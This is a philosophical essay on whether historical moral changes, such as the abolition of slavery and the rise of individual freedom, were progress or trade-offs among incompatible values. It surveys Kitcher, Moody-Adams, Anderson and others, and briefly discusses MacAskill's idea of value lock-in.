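# Moral change as progress or as a trade-off among incompatible values, and the case for and against locking in present values

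## What the dispute is about

Moral change is a shift in what a society values, permits or condemns. Gentlemen once answered an insult with a duel, families in imperial China bound their daughters' feet, and many states upheld slavery. Later generations gave up these practices and came to find them repellent. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such shifts. Some seem to correct a mistake, but others seem to give up one good for another, and it is much less clear that these can be called improvements. The answer affects how much confidence people should place in their present morality, and whether it would be wise to make that morality permanent.

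The abolition of slavery is the usual example of a society correcting a wrong, and almost everyone calls it progress. *Moral Progress* (Musschenga and Meynen, 2017), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes a paper in which Jeremy Evans groups the outlawing of slavery with the beginning of women's suffrage and the defeat of Nazism. Evans holds that people agree these were moral progress but disagree deeply about what moral progress is. Slaveholders lost cheap labour, yet hardly anyone now counts that loss when judging abolition morally.

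The growth of individual freedom is harder to classify. People in tightly knit villages often lacked the freedom to choose an occupation, a spouse and a religion, and to leave home to do it, but they had neighbours with a recognised duty to help them and a settled place among people they had known all their lives. Musschenga and Meynen record the common opinion that modern society has brought more individual freedom but less community and solidarity. Many who share that opinion describe the change only as an exchange.

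### The progress reading and the trade-off reading

The term "moral change" does not imply that the change is good or bad. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, count attitudes, values, norms and practices as parts of morality, so a change may begin in any of them. They also describe Robert Baker's classification of moral change: in a moral revolution, dissidents replace a whole framework of moral judgement; in a reform, they alter something within the framework; and in moral drift, a community's morality is transformed without anyone campaigning for it. Dissidents campaigned for abolition, but the weakening of close communities looks more like drift, since few people ever argued for it. A society that drifts may never consider whether the change is worth what is lost.

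After a deep moral change, people tend to find the old ways baffling. Kwame Anthony Appiah imagines them asking "What were we thinking?", and Baker writes that an abandoned outlook comes to seem unthinkable. A society that had changed for the worse would presumably feel the same bafflement, so it does not prove improvement. Musschenga and Meynen expect most Dutch people today to agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but they doubt that the sixteenth-century Dutch would agree.

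Musschenga and Meynen follow the philosopher Dale Jamieson in counting a moral change as progress only when the later state is better overall than the earlier one. They add that the two states must be causally linked, so an architect who alters a plan at random and happens on a better house has not made progress in designing it. Some steps along the way may make things worse, provided that the end is better than the beginning. Progress also does not require a perfect final state, since an athlete can keep improving even if no performance could be perfect.

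Most of the difficulty comes from the word "overall". If welfare were the only basic value, we could compare societies overall by finding out how much welfare each had. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, so a pluralist has to say how a gain in one counts against a loss in another. Jamieson calls his own definition the "naïve conception". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the definition works well for someone who accepts a single fixed principle of right action, but few people now do.

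The progress reading of a moral change is that it made things better overall. The trade-off reading is that the change gained one value by giving up another, without the further claim that the result is better overall. A defender of the progress reading can admit and even mourn real losses, so pointing to a loss does not refute it. The trade-off reading does not imply that the change was bad, or that the gains and losses were equal. Someone may hold it because they think there is no overall verdict, or only because they cannot work out what the verdict is. These are different positions, and writers do not always make clear which one they hold.

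Some of the disagreement is about which changes count as moral. Musschenga and Meynen distinguish a narrow conception of morality, which covers the limits that other beings' interests place on a person's pursuit of a good life, from a broad conception, which also covers what a good life is. Most writers on moral progress use the narrow one. On that conception, a decline in solidarity still counts as a moral loss, because solidarity is a way of treating other people. It is less clear that losing a sense of belonging counts, because this may make lives poorer without anyone having wronged anyone. A writer using the narrow conception could therefore leave it out and report progress, while one using the broad conception would report a trade-off.

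### A single change and the whole of history

We can ask whether a single change was progress or whether an entire period was, and the answers may differ. Musschenga and Meynen call progress partial when it occurs in one or a few domains of a society, and comprehensive when it occurs in all or most of them. They also distinguish local progress, which happens in some parts of the world, from global progress. The French Enlightenment writer Condorcet was ready to speak of the upward development of humanity as a whole, but few philosophers are now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most present defenders of progress share the modest view that it is possible, local and reversible.

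Michele Moody-Adams holds that moral progress is always local, and she infers that one can identify an instance of it without showing that all of a society's beliefs and practices are moving in the same direction. Philip Kitcher, whose theory of ethical progress is among the most detailed of recent ones, concedes that his theory cannot determine whether the move from "primitive" to "civilised" life was progressive. He does not think this leaves anyone uncertain about how to proceed.

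The wider question is harder partly because a society can improve in one domain while getting worse in another. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that trade makes people materially better off, but it arguably also does moral harm by widening inequalities of wealth and status. Moral beliefs can also change without a matching change in behaviour. Many people in Western societies now accept that the interests of animals deserve weight, but most of them still eat the products of factory farms. The answer also depends heavily on the starting point. Markus Christen, Darcia Narvaez and Eveline Gutzwiller, in a paper that Musschenga and Meynen summarise, compare modern life with that of small hunter-gatherer bands, whose members depended on generosity and sharing to survive. Against that baseline, present levels of organised violence and environmental destruction can look like moral decline.

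A person can therefore consistently see abolition as progress and the modern age as a trade-off among incompatible values. Admirable reforms do not settle how to judge a whole era, and someone who cannot make that judgment need not doubt the reforms as a result.

### Incompatible, incommensurable, incomparable

People arguing about what a society gained and lost often conflate three claims about values. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes them in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013).

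Two values are incompatible when no one life or society can fully realise both. Isaiah Berlin, the political philosopher most closely associated with the idea, thought this was true of knowledge and happiness, and of justice and mercy. Someone who finds out that their spouse has been unfaithful gains knowledge but may become much less happy. The incompatibility does not settle which value matters more, and the betrayed spouse may be quite certain that it was better to know.

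Values are incommensurable when they share no common scale of measurement. In Chang's example, nobody can sensibly claim that the fairness of progressive taxation is three times as valuable as the pleasure of eating blueberry pie. Such values may still be comparable, because one thing can rank above another even if there is no amount by which it ranks higher, much as a person can put their priorities in order without giving each of them a score. Chang also allows for rough measures, which give a range where no exact figure exists.

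Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a somewhat higher salary, should make it the better choice, but to most people it does not seem to. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and often use it to argue that some options are incomparable. Critics reply that the case shows only that "better" is a vague word. Chang thinks the two careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which still counts as a way of comparing them.

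A comparison also has to be made in some particular respect. Two careers might be incomparable in the well-being they offer, even though one plainly gives more financial security. Similarly, the question of whether a society's old way of life was better has no answer until someone specifies what it was supposed to be better for, or which values the comparison includes.

A society may be unable to have both the fullest individual freedom and the closest communities, and there may be no common unit for measuring them. Even if both claims are true, modern society could still be better or worse overall than the society it replaced. To show that no overall verdict exists, a defender of the trade-off reading would have to establish the much stronger claim that the two societies are incomparable with respect to the values at stake.

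The vocabulary is unsettled. Musschenga and Meynen list three meanings of "incommensurability": values lack a common unit of measurement, a gain in one value cannot make up for the loss of another, or the values are incomparable. In the 2021 version of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh encouraged writers to reserve "incommensurable" for the lack of a common scale. In the June 2025 revision, they apply the word to options when neither is better and they are not equally good, as in Raz's example of the careers. Chang's terms separate the ideas most clearly and are the ones to keep in mind below. She calls values without a common scale "incommensurable" and options without a ranking "incomparable".

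### What moral claims are about

Whether any change can count as an improvement depends partly on what makes a moral claim true, which is a question for metaethics. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and that a society progresses by discovering them and living by them. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on the standpoint of people reasoning about how to act, so progress is roughly a matter of reasoning and acting better from that standpoint. Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to some system of values, usually a culture's. Jesse Prinz, a relativist, argues that so-called moral progress is only "moral conversion", in which the new values look better because people judge them by those same values. On his view, the abolition of slavery could still have improved well-being or social stability, but it was not a moral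 improvement. Metaethics does not settle the dispute by itself, though. No paper in Musschenga and Meynen's issue defends the thesis that talk of moral progress requires realism. A realist can also believe that several real values conflict, and so accept the trade-off reading of many changes.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs for a very long time and has become very hard to change. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compares the present to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but will eventually cool and set. The comparison depends partly on the idea that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", which Crooked Timber's review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious.

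Definitions of value lock-in differ in strictness. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a short reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill criticises definitions that require change to be impossible, because he wants the term to cover rulers who could change their values but never do. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values; afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, as MacAskill accepts, and the values that survive need not form a single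 rigid code. MacAskill thinks that advanced AI could cause such a lock-in within the lifetimes of people alive today.

The dispute about past moral change affects what there is to fear from locking in present values. If the great changes corrected errors, present morality probably contains errors too, some of which its adherents cannot see, and lock-in might preserve one of them. If the changes were trade-offs among incompatible values, present morality might contain no errors and still be only one of several good options, and lock-in would shut out the others. Lock-in could do both, since a society can be mistaken about some matters and, on others, have settled on one of several good ways of living.

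## Moral progress as solving problems

Anyone who calls a moral change progress has to say what made the later state better than the earlier one. A common answer is that the society moved closer to an ideal, such as perfect justice. According to the problem-solving model, people instead make moral progress by overcoming problems in how they live together, and they can do this without knowing what a perfect society would be like. The model goes back to the American pragmatist John Dewey. More recently, Amanda Roth and Philip Kitcher have defended versions of it, and Elizabeth Anderson has taken a similar approach to the abolition of slavery.

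Dewey compared moral judgement with medicine. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that a doctor starts by examining the patient in front of her, not by setting a standard of perfect health to measure patients against. She finds out what is wrong and chooses a treatment that should deal with it. If a man who came in with a fever and a bad cough can now breathe easily and go back to work, she can tell that he is better, even though she could not describe the healthiest possible human being. Doctors do use general criteria of health, but Dewey thought these came from experience with earlier cases.

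### From a felt trouble to a tested solution

Suppose that in a small band, whoever kills an animal eats as much of it as he likes. Others go hungry and fights break out. At first, people may know only that life in the band has become tense. They then need a diagnosis. They might blame one greedy hunter, a run of bad luck, or the absence of any rule about meat. The diagnosis matters because driving out the greedy hunter will do little good if the next successful one behaves the same way. If they settle on the missing rule, someone may propose that every hunter must share his kill.

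The band then lives by the rule for a while. This trial can reveal problems nobody foresaw, such as hunters hiding small game, or people who stop hunting because they will eat anyway. Finally, the band judges whether the original trouble has gone. If people are still hungry and fighting, the band changes the rule or the diagnosis.

This last judgement refers to the trouble the band started with, so it does not require an idea of a perfect band. But it is not purely factual. The fights might stop because the hunters have frightened everyone else into silence. To say whether that solved the problem, the band has to decide whether the problem was the fighting or the hunger.

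Roth defends the general approach in *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (2012). She rejects the idea that progress needs a fixed end-state. It counts in her favour that people are much surer that abolishing slavery was progress than they are of any description of such an end-state. She also rejects fixed standards. The deepest moral changes alter the standards by which people judge, and Roth wants an account on which these radical changes can be progress but not every change is.

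Meeting both halves of that demand is hard, as the growing acceptance of same-sex relationships illustrates. Acceptance was a lapse by the standards of those who condemned such relationships, so if the old standards decide the matter, a radical change can never be progress. Acceptance was an obvious gain by the standards of those who approve of them, but if the new standards decide, nearly every change will look like progress, as Prinz objects.

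The problem-solving model judges a change in values by whether it solved a problem that existed before the change. Many gay people lived in hiding or in fear of prison while the old morality was still dominant, and we can ask whether their situation improved. A defender of that morality might have replied that they had brought the trouble on themselves. People can therefore still disagree about whether something was a problem, but that is often easier to settle than whose values are better.

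### Kitcher on failures of altruism

Kitcher adds a theory of what morality is for. His *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012), a summary of his book from the year before, starts with the social life of apes. He calls an animal a psychological altruist if it adjusts its wishes, feelings and intentions to those it perceives in others, without hoping to get something back later. Chimpanzees and bonobos could not live in mixed groups without some such altruism, but it is patchy. An animal may ignore a member of another coalition, or grab a tempting reward, and the group then has to spend a long time grooming to restore peace.

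Our ancestors probably lived in much the same way until they learned to check themselves before acting. Kitcher thinks this check was at first little more than a fearful "Don't do that!", and that groups later strengthened it with respect for ancestors and gods, pride, and solidarity until it became something like a conscience. The earliest rules required people to share and forbade violence. They were remedies for altruism failures, cases where one member of the group does not respond to what another plainly wants or needs. Kitcher calls ethics a social technology whose original function was to remedy these failures.

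Kitcher admits that much of this is conjecture. He wants to show how ethics could have developed without divine revelation or a special faculty for perceiving values, and he does not claim that it happened in exactly this way. Critics think he is still too confident. Mantzavinos (2012), in *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, has a student complain to a character named Kitcher that the idea of early humans agreeing on rules around a campfire is "wild speculation". The student prefers Friedrich Hayek's account, in which individuals imitate those who do well, and groups with useful rules outgrow their rivals without anyone deliberating about the rules. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that the genealogy of morals starts well before the altruism failures that Kitcher dates to about 50,000 years ago.

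A defender of the problem-solving model can accept most of this, because people today can identify a problem and check whether a reform removed it, whatever happened in the Stone Age. But Kitcher also uses the prehistory to try to establish what ethics is for, and it matters much more for that purpose.

### Progress without a destination

A technology can improve without approaching an ideal. Engineers had no perfect transport system in mind when they made travel faster by inventing cars and aircraft. These inventions created a need for better roads, landing strips, traffic signals and safety inspections, and meeting each of these needs was a further improvement. Kitcher thinks ethics progresses similarly, by fulfilling its functions more thoroughly and efficiently, including functions it acquires along the way. In *Social Progress* (2017) he defends a conception of progress that is pragmatic,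 in that it measures a society's success in overcoming its problems without reference to a final goal, and local, in that it applies to particular changes.

Many philosophers would object that a change in moral belief is progress only if the new belief is true, or at least nearer the truth. Kitcher instead explains moral truth in terms of progress. He bases much of his case on John Woolman, a Quaker who campaigned against slavery in eighteenth-century America. As a young man, Woolman drew up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman at his employer's request, and afterwards he felt uneasy about it. He discussed it with other Quakers, compared his feelings with scripture, and argued with people who defended slavery. He became confident that slavery was wrong only after a good deal of this discussion and reflection.

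Kitcher contrasts Woolman with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen fluoresce. We can explain Röntgen's new belief by pointing to what he observed. But thousands of Woolman's contemporaries did what he had done and felt no unease, and Kitcher sees no plausible account of how Woolman alone perceived that slavery was wrong. He thinks Woolman reopened a conversation about how people should live together. A moral realist could reply that Woolman came to know a moral truth through his long reflection, since people also learn mathematical truths without observing anything like a glowing screen. The case is better evidence that moral insight is slow and social than that there was nothing to discover.

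Kitcher calls a moral statement "true" if it corresponds to a rule that people adopted in a progressive change and would keep through an endless series of further progressive changes. His best candidates are vague generalisations such as "it is wrong to initiate violence". Sometimes a statement and its denial may both fail this test, and traditions that disagree about it could go on making progress forever without converging.

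The functions of ethics can conflict, as speed and safety do in transport. Early ethical rules kept members of a band roughly equal and met everyone's basic needs. They also encouraged people to produce more, so groups divided up the work and created specialised roles. People then came to want lives in which they could develop their talents, and Kitcher counts expanding the opportunities for such lives as a later function of ethics. But this expansion brought inequality, and attention shifted from everyone's wishes to the flourishing of the gifted. A society that served the later function better therefore often served the original one worse.

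Kitcher considers two simple ways of judging such a change. The strict rule, modelled on the economist Vilfredo Pareto's test of improvement, counts a change as progress only if no function suffers, so hardly any large reform would pass. The permissive rule requires only that the change serve some function better, however much it harms the others, and almost any change would meet it. Kitcher rejects both and says that people have to deliberate about each package of gains and losses. This leaves open how they should compare the gains with the losses, a question that formal methods of ranking states of society are also meant to answer.

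Kitcher proposes putting renewed weight on the original function, so that everyone has a serious and equal opportunity to live a worthwhile life. He offers this only as a proposal because he thinks there are no experts in ethics. A reader who gives more weight to exceptional achievement may judge some of the same historical changes differently. Kitcher comes quite close to the trade-off reading when he allows that a conflict of functions may have no resolution.

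### Conversation as the test of a solution

A new rule may relieve one group's trouble by passing it to another. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher sets out a method for telling whether a proposed solution is good. He studies the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann reports from an interview that Kitcher thinks such changes have been needlessly slow and unsteady, although the acceptance of same-sex love came unusually quickly. He believes his method, which he calls democratic contractualism, could have made progress faster and more thorough.

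Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the eleven principles of Kitcher's method. A situation is problematic at first sight if someone resents that the accepted morality permits it. Since a society cannot investigate every complaint at once, Kitcher has a well-informed group pick out the urgent ones, starting from a presumption of sympathy with those who complain. An urgent complaint leads to an inquiry, which should approximate an ideal conversation. Such a conversation represents the perspective of everyone with a stake in the matter, uses the best available information, and takes place among people who are "mutually engaged". A solution is justified if the participants in an ideal conversation would endorse adopting it, and a change is progressive if people would retain it through an indefinite series of further justified solutions.

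In the *Précis*, Kitcher describes mutual engagement as a conversation in which participants notice what others want and adjust their own preferences to give those wants some priority. If two people's wants still clash, the participants consider the reactions many other people would have to the clash, and how still others would assess those reactions. Kitcher compares this with a loving family working through a difficult decision. He thinks the conversation should in principle include every human being, even those not yet born. Because that is impossible, smaller groups of people from different backgrounds have to stand in for the rest. In the interview with Hermann, he called Emmanuel Macron's Citizens' Convention on Climate, an assembly of French citizens, a good start.

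Even an excellent conversation may end in disagreement. In some such cases, Kitcher would let a group that favours one answer live by it, provided its members join willingly and others have reviewed the plan and found it permissible. He calls these trials "experiments of living", a phrase he borrows from John Stuart Mill. People who expect an experiment to fail can still accept it as legitimate if they agree that the question is unresolved.

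The test is hard to apply. Nobody can observe an ideal conversation, so people have to estimate what it would conclude, and they are likely to imagine one that agrees with them. Any judgement that a change was progress also remains provisional, because nobody can observe an indefinite series of later solutions, though we may reasonably be confident about abolition. Braddock and Rosenberg also doubt that long-term moral progress is likely enough to support the kind of objectivity Kitcher wants for ethics.

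### Deepening old concepts

Michele Moody-Adams describes progress differently in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), distinguishing progress in beliefs from progress in practices. Moral beliefs progress when people more deeply understand moral concepts they already have, and practices progress when people build that understanding into their behaviour and institutions. She denies that progress in belief produces wholly new moral concepts.

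Her example is the naming of sexual harassment, which Miranda Fricker recounts in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor had repeatedly molested her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had no word for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and the authorities rejected her claim. She then met with other women at the university, and they discovered that nearly all of them had been through something similar. In 1975 they named it "sexual harassment".

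The episode fits the problem-solving model well. Wood felt that something was wrong but had no diagnosis, and the women reached one by comparing experiences. Moody-Adams would say that people came to understand better what concepts such as justice had already required. On her view, an employer in 1960 who sincerely believed in treating people fairly was already committed to condemning the professor's conduct, whether or not he realized it. On the problem-solving model, the answer need not have been contained in the older concepts, and people may have had to invent part of it. In *Moral Articulation*, Congdon (2023) asks whether those who coined twentieth-century terms such as "genocide", "racism" and "hate speech" were naming moral realities that already existed fully formed.

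Moody-Adams rejects Roth's account. She finds it plausible, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam held, that moral "problems" do not have solutions. Putnam suggested that we think of moral disputes as we do of court cases, where the court must reach a decision even though reasonable people will go on disagreeing. This counts against anyone who expects moral problems to have final answers, as puzzles do, but less against Kitcher, who expects every solution to create new difficulties and thinks the ethical project will never be finished. Moody-Adams also thinks the pioneers of moral change are often moral experts to whom others should look for guidance, while Kitcher denies that moral experts exist.

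Hermann has challenged Moody-Adams's view that insight comes first and practice follows. In *The dynamics of moral progress* she argues that beliefs and practices change together, driven mainly by changes in the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people make moral judgements. The Cornell case partly supports her, because women could more easily compare experiences and see a pattern once many of them had paid jobs and met to discuss their working lives. But this is compatible with the claim that the women deepened an old concept, since the changed conditions may have enabled them to do so.

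### Who decides what counts as a problem

Dewey's doctor rarely has to persuade patients that a fever is a problem, but people often disagree about what counts as a moral problem. Many slaveholders considered escapes and revolts a serious problem but did not see slavery itself as one. If those with power decide which problems deserve attention, a society can efficiently solve the problems it recognises while leaving its worst injustices in place.

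Kitcher answers by letting anyone who resents a situation raise a challenge. Resentment only starts an inquiry, so a slaveholder's resentment of abolition does not show that abolition was wrong. If powerful people say that the challengers are the kind of people who do not deserve sympathy, Kitcher's principles require a separate inquiry into that claim. This would apply to men's claim that women were too delicate for politics.

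Some people do not resent how others treat them, because societies, as Kitcher himself emphasises, teach their members to accept the local morality. A woman who has learned from childhood that she is unfit for public life, for example, may never complain of her exclusion. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review periodically their restrictions on what different groups may aspire to, even when no one has challenged them. This is a sensible precaution, but the reviewers will have grown up with the same assumptions.

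A more damaging form of the objection concerns power. Kellogg quotes a commentator on Kitcher's lectures who says that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which the oppressed eventually seized some of it from those who dominated them. American women, for example, had to fight for the vote rather than being invited to a sympathetic conversation about it. When officials in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices ruled against her. The Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationally only in 1920, after decades of campaigning and a war that had brought many women into the workforce.

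Kellogg himself thinks that neither conversation nor the seizure of power adequately explains how people on opposing sides come to change firm preferences. Those preferences rest on habits, which often shift during a conflict. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who built a device that patients could use to end their own lives. Kevorkian's conviction for homicide in 1999 opened the debate to considerations beyond whether such deaths were suicide or homicide, and legal systems for assisted dying have since spread fairly widely. The public still disagrees about assisted dying, but Kellogg finds the dispute more settled than the one over abortion.

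Kitcher can reply that what causes a moral change is separate from what makes it progress. A protest may force people to discuss something they had refused to discuss, and we can still use the ideal conversation to judge the result. He accepts that the actual debate about slavery was badly distorted because it excluded the slaves. I find this reply persuasive as a defence of his test for progress, but it does not defend his hope that a better method would have brought the reforms sooner, because people who benefit from an injustice can decline to take part.

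The rules of the ideal conversation are themselves moral rules, because they require participants to count everyone and respond to everyone's wishes. An aristocrat who thinks that only the well-born matter would reject them. Kitcher answers that a view about what is good and a view about how to settle moral questions have to fit together, and that his do. He doubts that anyone who wants to ignore large groups of people can offer a workable method, or even a principled way of saying whom to ignore. But aristocratic and slaveholding societies lasted for many centuries with fairly clear rules about who counted. Those rules may have been indefensible, but they evidently worked, so Kitcher needs "everyone counts" as a moral premise because coherence alone cannot establish it.

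### New problems and bad functions

Solutions often create new problems. The hunting band's sharing rule may leave it with too few willing hunters, and on Kitcher's account such rules eventually led to specialised work and inequality. If every solution creates new problems, societies may seem only to exchange one set of problems for another.

The doctor's case suggests a reply. A drug that cures pneumonia but causes a rash has made the patient better, because the rash is a much smaller problem. Likewise, a reform can be progress despite its side effects if the problems it leaves are less serious than those it removed. We have to compare how serious the problems are rather than count them, since one grave problem can outweigh a dozen minor ones. This is easy with pneumonia and a rash but may be very hard with loneliness and a lack of freedom. A solution can also shut out a way of life that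 nobody had thought of as a problem or a solution, and Heng Ying has criticised the model along these lines.

The other difficulty is that a practice may perform a bad function well. Foot-binding helped families in imperial China arrange good marriages for their daughters, and from the families' point of view it solved a real problem. A more reliable way of binding feet would have solved it better, but few people would call that moral progress. Hayek's account of how rules spread makes this difficulty more serious. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, the student measures a group's success by its population size or growth, and by that measure a morality that helped a group conquer its neighbours could count as very successful.

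A defender of the model should reply that the girls had a problem too. Foot-binding caused them pain and left them disabled, and solving their parents' problem by harming them is an altruism failure in Kitcher's sense. The test is then whether a practice meets the needs of everyone it affects, and foot-binding fails that test however skilfully people do it.

It is less clear that Kitcher's theory of the function of ethics entitles him to this reply. Allen Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012), argues that Kitcher sometimes describes the original function as remedying altruism failures to avoid their social costs, such as fighting, and sometimes as simply remedying altruism failures. The difference matters when the victims are too weak to cause trouble. A society that has thoroughly cowed its slaves has little left to fix if the function is to avoid social costs,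 but the slaves' suffering is still a problem if the function is to remedy the failures themselves. Buchanan says that Kitcher does not explain how a practice with the narrower function came to have the wider one, and would need a fuller account of how humans became able to reflect on their norms and revise them.

Kitcher's comparison with transport offers part of an answer. Technologies acquire functions that their inventors never intended, and the wider function could have arisen in the same way. But a practice can also acquire bad functions this way, so we cannot use its history to decide which ones to serve. The method in *Moral Progress* depends less on the original function, because an inquiry begins with the complaints of the people affected. In the hunting band, those who were still hungry could object even after the fighting had stopped.

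## The abolition of slavery and the case for real progress

If any moral change was progress, the abolition of slavery was. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson called it "unequivocal moral progress" in a 2018 podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, although she thinks the racism that people developed to justify slavery still shapes American criminal justice. It is harder to say how we know it was progress, because people today judge abolition by values that abolitionists helped to spread, and their approval could be no more than what Prinz calls moral conversion. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) set out to show that people had learned something, without assuming that their present beliefs are correct.

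Anderson looks at how people came to hold each belief. A drug trial is more trustworthy when neither the doctors nor the patients know who is taking the real drug, because their hopes can't influence the results. She thinks moral beliefs similarly deserve more confidence when they are formed in ways that counteract predictable biases. Such beliefs could still be false. But if people defended slavery largely because of a bias, and rejected it once something had corrected the bias, their later view deserves more confidence.

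### How power distorts moral judgement

Anderson began a 2014 lecture on Britain with John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that Newton captained slave ships before he became a priest, and that he raped, tortured and killed captives on his voyages. He was deeply religious at the time and had no scruples about this. He came to regard it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. His captives must have objected from the start, but he could ignore them.

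Anderson's explanation is that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right. They can impose rules on people who have no real choice, and then mistake obedience for acceptance. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were content and better off than Northern wage workers, whose employers dismissed them in a recession. Many of these slaveholders seem to have been sincere.

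Great inequality also weakens sympathy. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell retell Tocqueville's story of an aristocratic Frenchwoman who wrote her daughter an affectionate letter full of concern for the family. In the same letter she approved of how the authorities had responded to a tax protest in the neighbouring village, by breaking the leader on the wheel and hanging thirteen others. An unjust society can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If it bars a group from all but the most basic schooling and confines its members to menial work, they will have few chances to show their abilities, and other people will take their lack of achievement as proof of inferiority.

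Opponents of slavery had biases too. Condorcet thought that slavery and the subjection of women both violated people's rights. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he proposed to free most slaves only after decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. Anderson sees racial bias in this difference. Most Latin American states later freed their slaves gradually, also largely to give owners time to adjust, and many people laboured without pay for decades in the meantime.

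Argument alone did little to correct slaveholders' views. White abolitionists in America appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God, but slaveholders accepted both principles and disputed how they applied. A slaveholder who believed that Black people needed a master could sincerely say that he treated his slaves as he would want to be treated if he were like them.

### Resistance as evidence

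Anderson is a contractualist, which means she thinks the right moral principles are those that everyone could will together. If so, philosophers cannot discover them alone, because they have to know what other people can accept. The best evidence of that comes from those who suffer under a rule. Slaves broke tools, left plantations without a pass, killed and ate their owners' pigs, and escaped. Anderson interprets each of these acts as a declaration that they did not accept the system. She uses "contention" for the wider practice of complaining about rules, demanding new ones and disrupting the old ones, which includes petitions, lawsuits and revolutions.

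The escapes also undermined the slaveholders' claim that slaves were better off than free workers. Slaves steadily fled north, but free workers did not travel south in comparable numbers to become slaves. This counts against the claim even for someone who does not value freedom above comfort, because the claim was about which life was better for the people living it.

Anderson's later work on Latin America gives enslaved people a much larger part in abolition than the familiar story in which Britain and France led the way. According to Heng's summary in *Moral change* (2024), the slaves of the French colony of Saint-Domingue carried out the first successful slave revolt in world history and had won recognition of their freedom from the French National Convention by 1794. When Napoleon tried to restore slavery, they defeated his army, and in 1804 they founded Haiti, where abolition was unconditional.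 The British Parliament did not pass its Slavery Abolition Act until 1833, after a long campaign in which British abolitionists used petitions, sugar boycotts and criticism of lawmakers.

Resistance does not by itself prove a rule unjust, just as resentment does not on Kitcher's account. Slaveholders in the American South also resisted abolition, by fighting a civil war, and social movements can be reactionary, according to the University of Bath's summary. To distinguish the slaveholders' resistance from the slaves', we have to compare what each side refused to accept. No one could expect the slaves to accept living at another person's command, but the slaveholders could have accepted giving up that command. This test is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which demands are reasonable as well as on the amount of protest.

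The account also fits some moral changes badly. Farm animals, young children and people not yet born cannot organise, but many countries have laws to protect them. Other people must have brought about these laws through argument, sympathy or both. Protest from below may therefore be the best corrective when the victims can speak and the powerful are not listening, but not the only way a society learns.

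### The "mighty experiment"

Anderson, like Kitcher, is interested in experiments of living. People misjudge how even carefully considered decisions will turn out, and they may also misjudge a new arrangement they have only imagined. So she thinks a society has to live under a moral principle and see whether the people affected can accept the results.

British politicians used the same language about emancipation. The historian Dexter Gabriel, in the *Introduction* (2023) to *Jubilee's Experiment*, reports that Edward Stanley, the Colonial Secretary, presented abolition to Parliament in 1833 as a "mighty experiment". The Act took effect on 1 August 1834 and covered some 800,000 people, most of them in the British Caribbean. Most became "apprentices", still under the control of planters who regulated their work and movements, and gained full freedom only in 1838, after further agitation in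 Britain and the colonies. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and nothing to the slaves.

The economic results were poor by the planters' standards. Jamaica's sugar output fell to about half its former level within a few years of full freedom, and several other colonies struggled through the 1840s. Barbados kept its output up, largely because estates occupied most of the land and freed people had few alternatives to plantation work. In Jamaica, many could move to unused land and grow their own food.

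Much of the dispute was about how to judge the experiment. American abolitionists, who followed it closely, looked at whether freed people were more productive than slaves had been and whether their education, religion and morals had improved. Their opponents said that emancipation had brought ruin and disorder, and warned that it would do the same in the United States. Because the abolitionists had promised that free labour would outproduce slavery, a bad sugar harvest counted as evidence against emancipation.

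Freed people had aims of their own. They demanded fair contracts, went on strike, took complaints to magistrates or left the plantations, and many refused to let missionaries tell them how to worship or run their families. These choices were part of the reason output fell. When a woman who had cut cane from dawn to dusk began spending her afternoons on her own garden, plantation output figures recorded the lost sugar but not the time she had gained.

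Anderson judges the experiment by whether the people who produce the goods of civilisation have enough leisure, income and freedom to enjoy them. By that standard, as Heng reports, emancipation was a great success because freed West Indians had relative leisure and prosperity. Heng objects to the general approach because she thinks Anderson, like Kitcher and Moody-Adams, treats the advance of liberal values as the measure of progress and so neglects people who live by other values.

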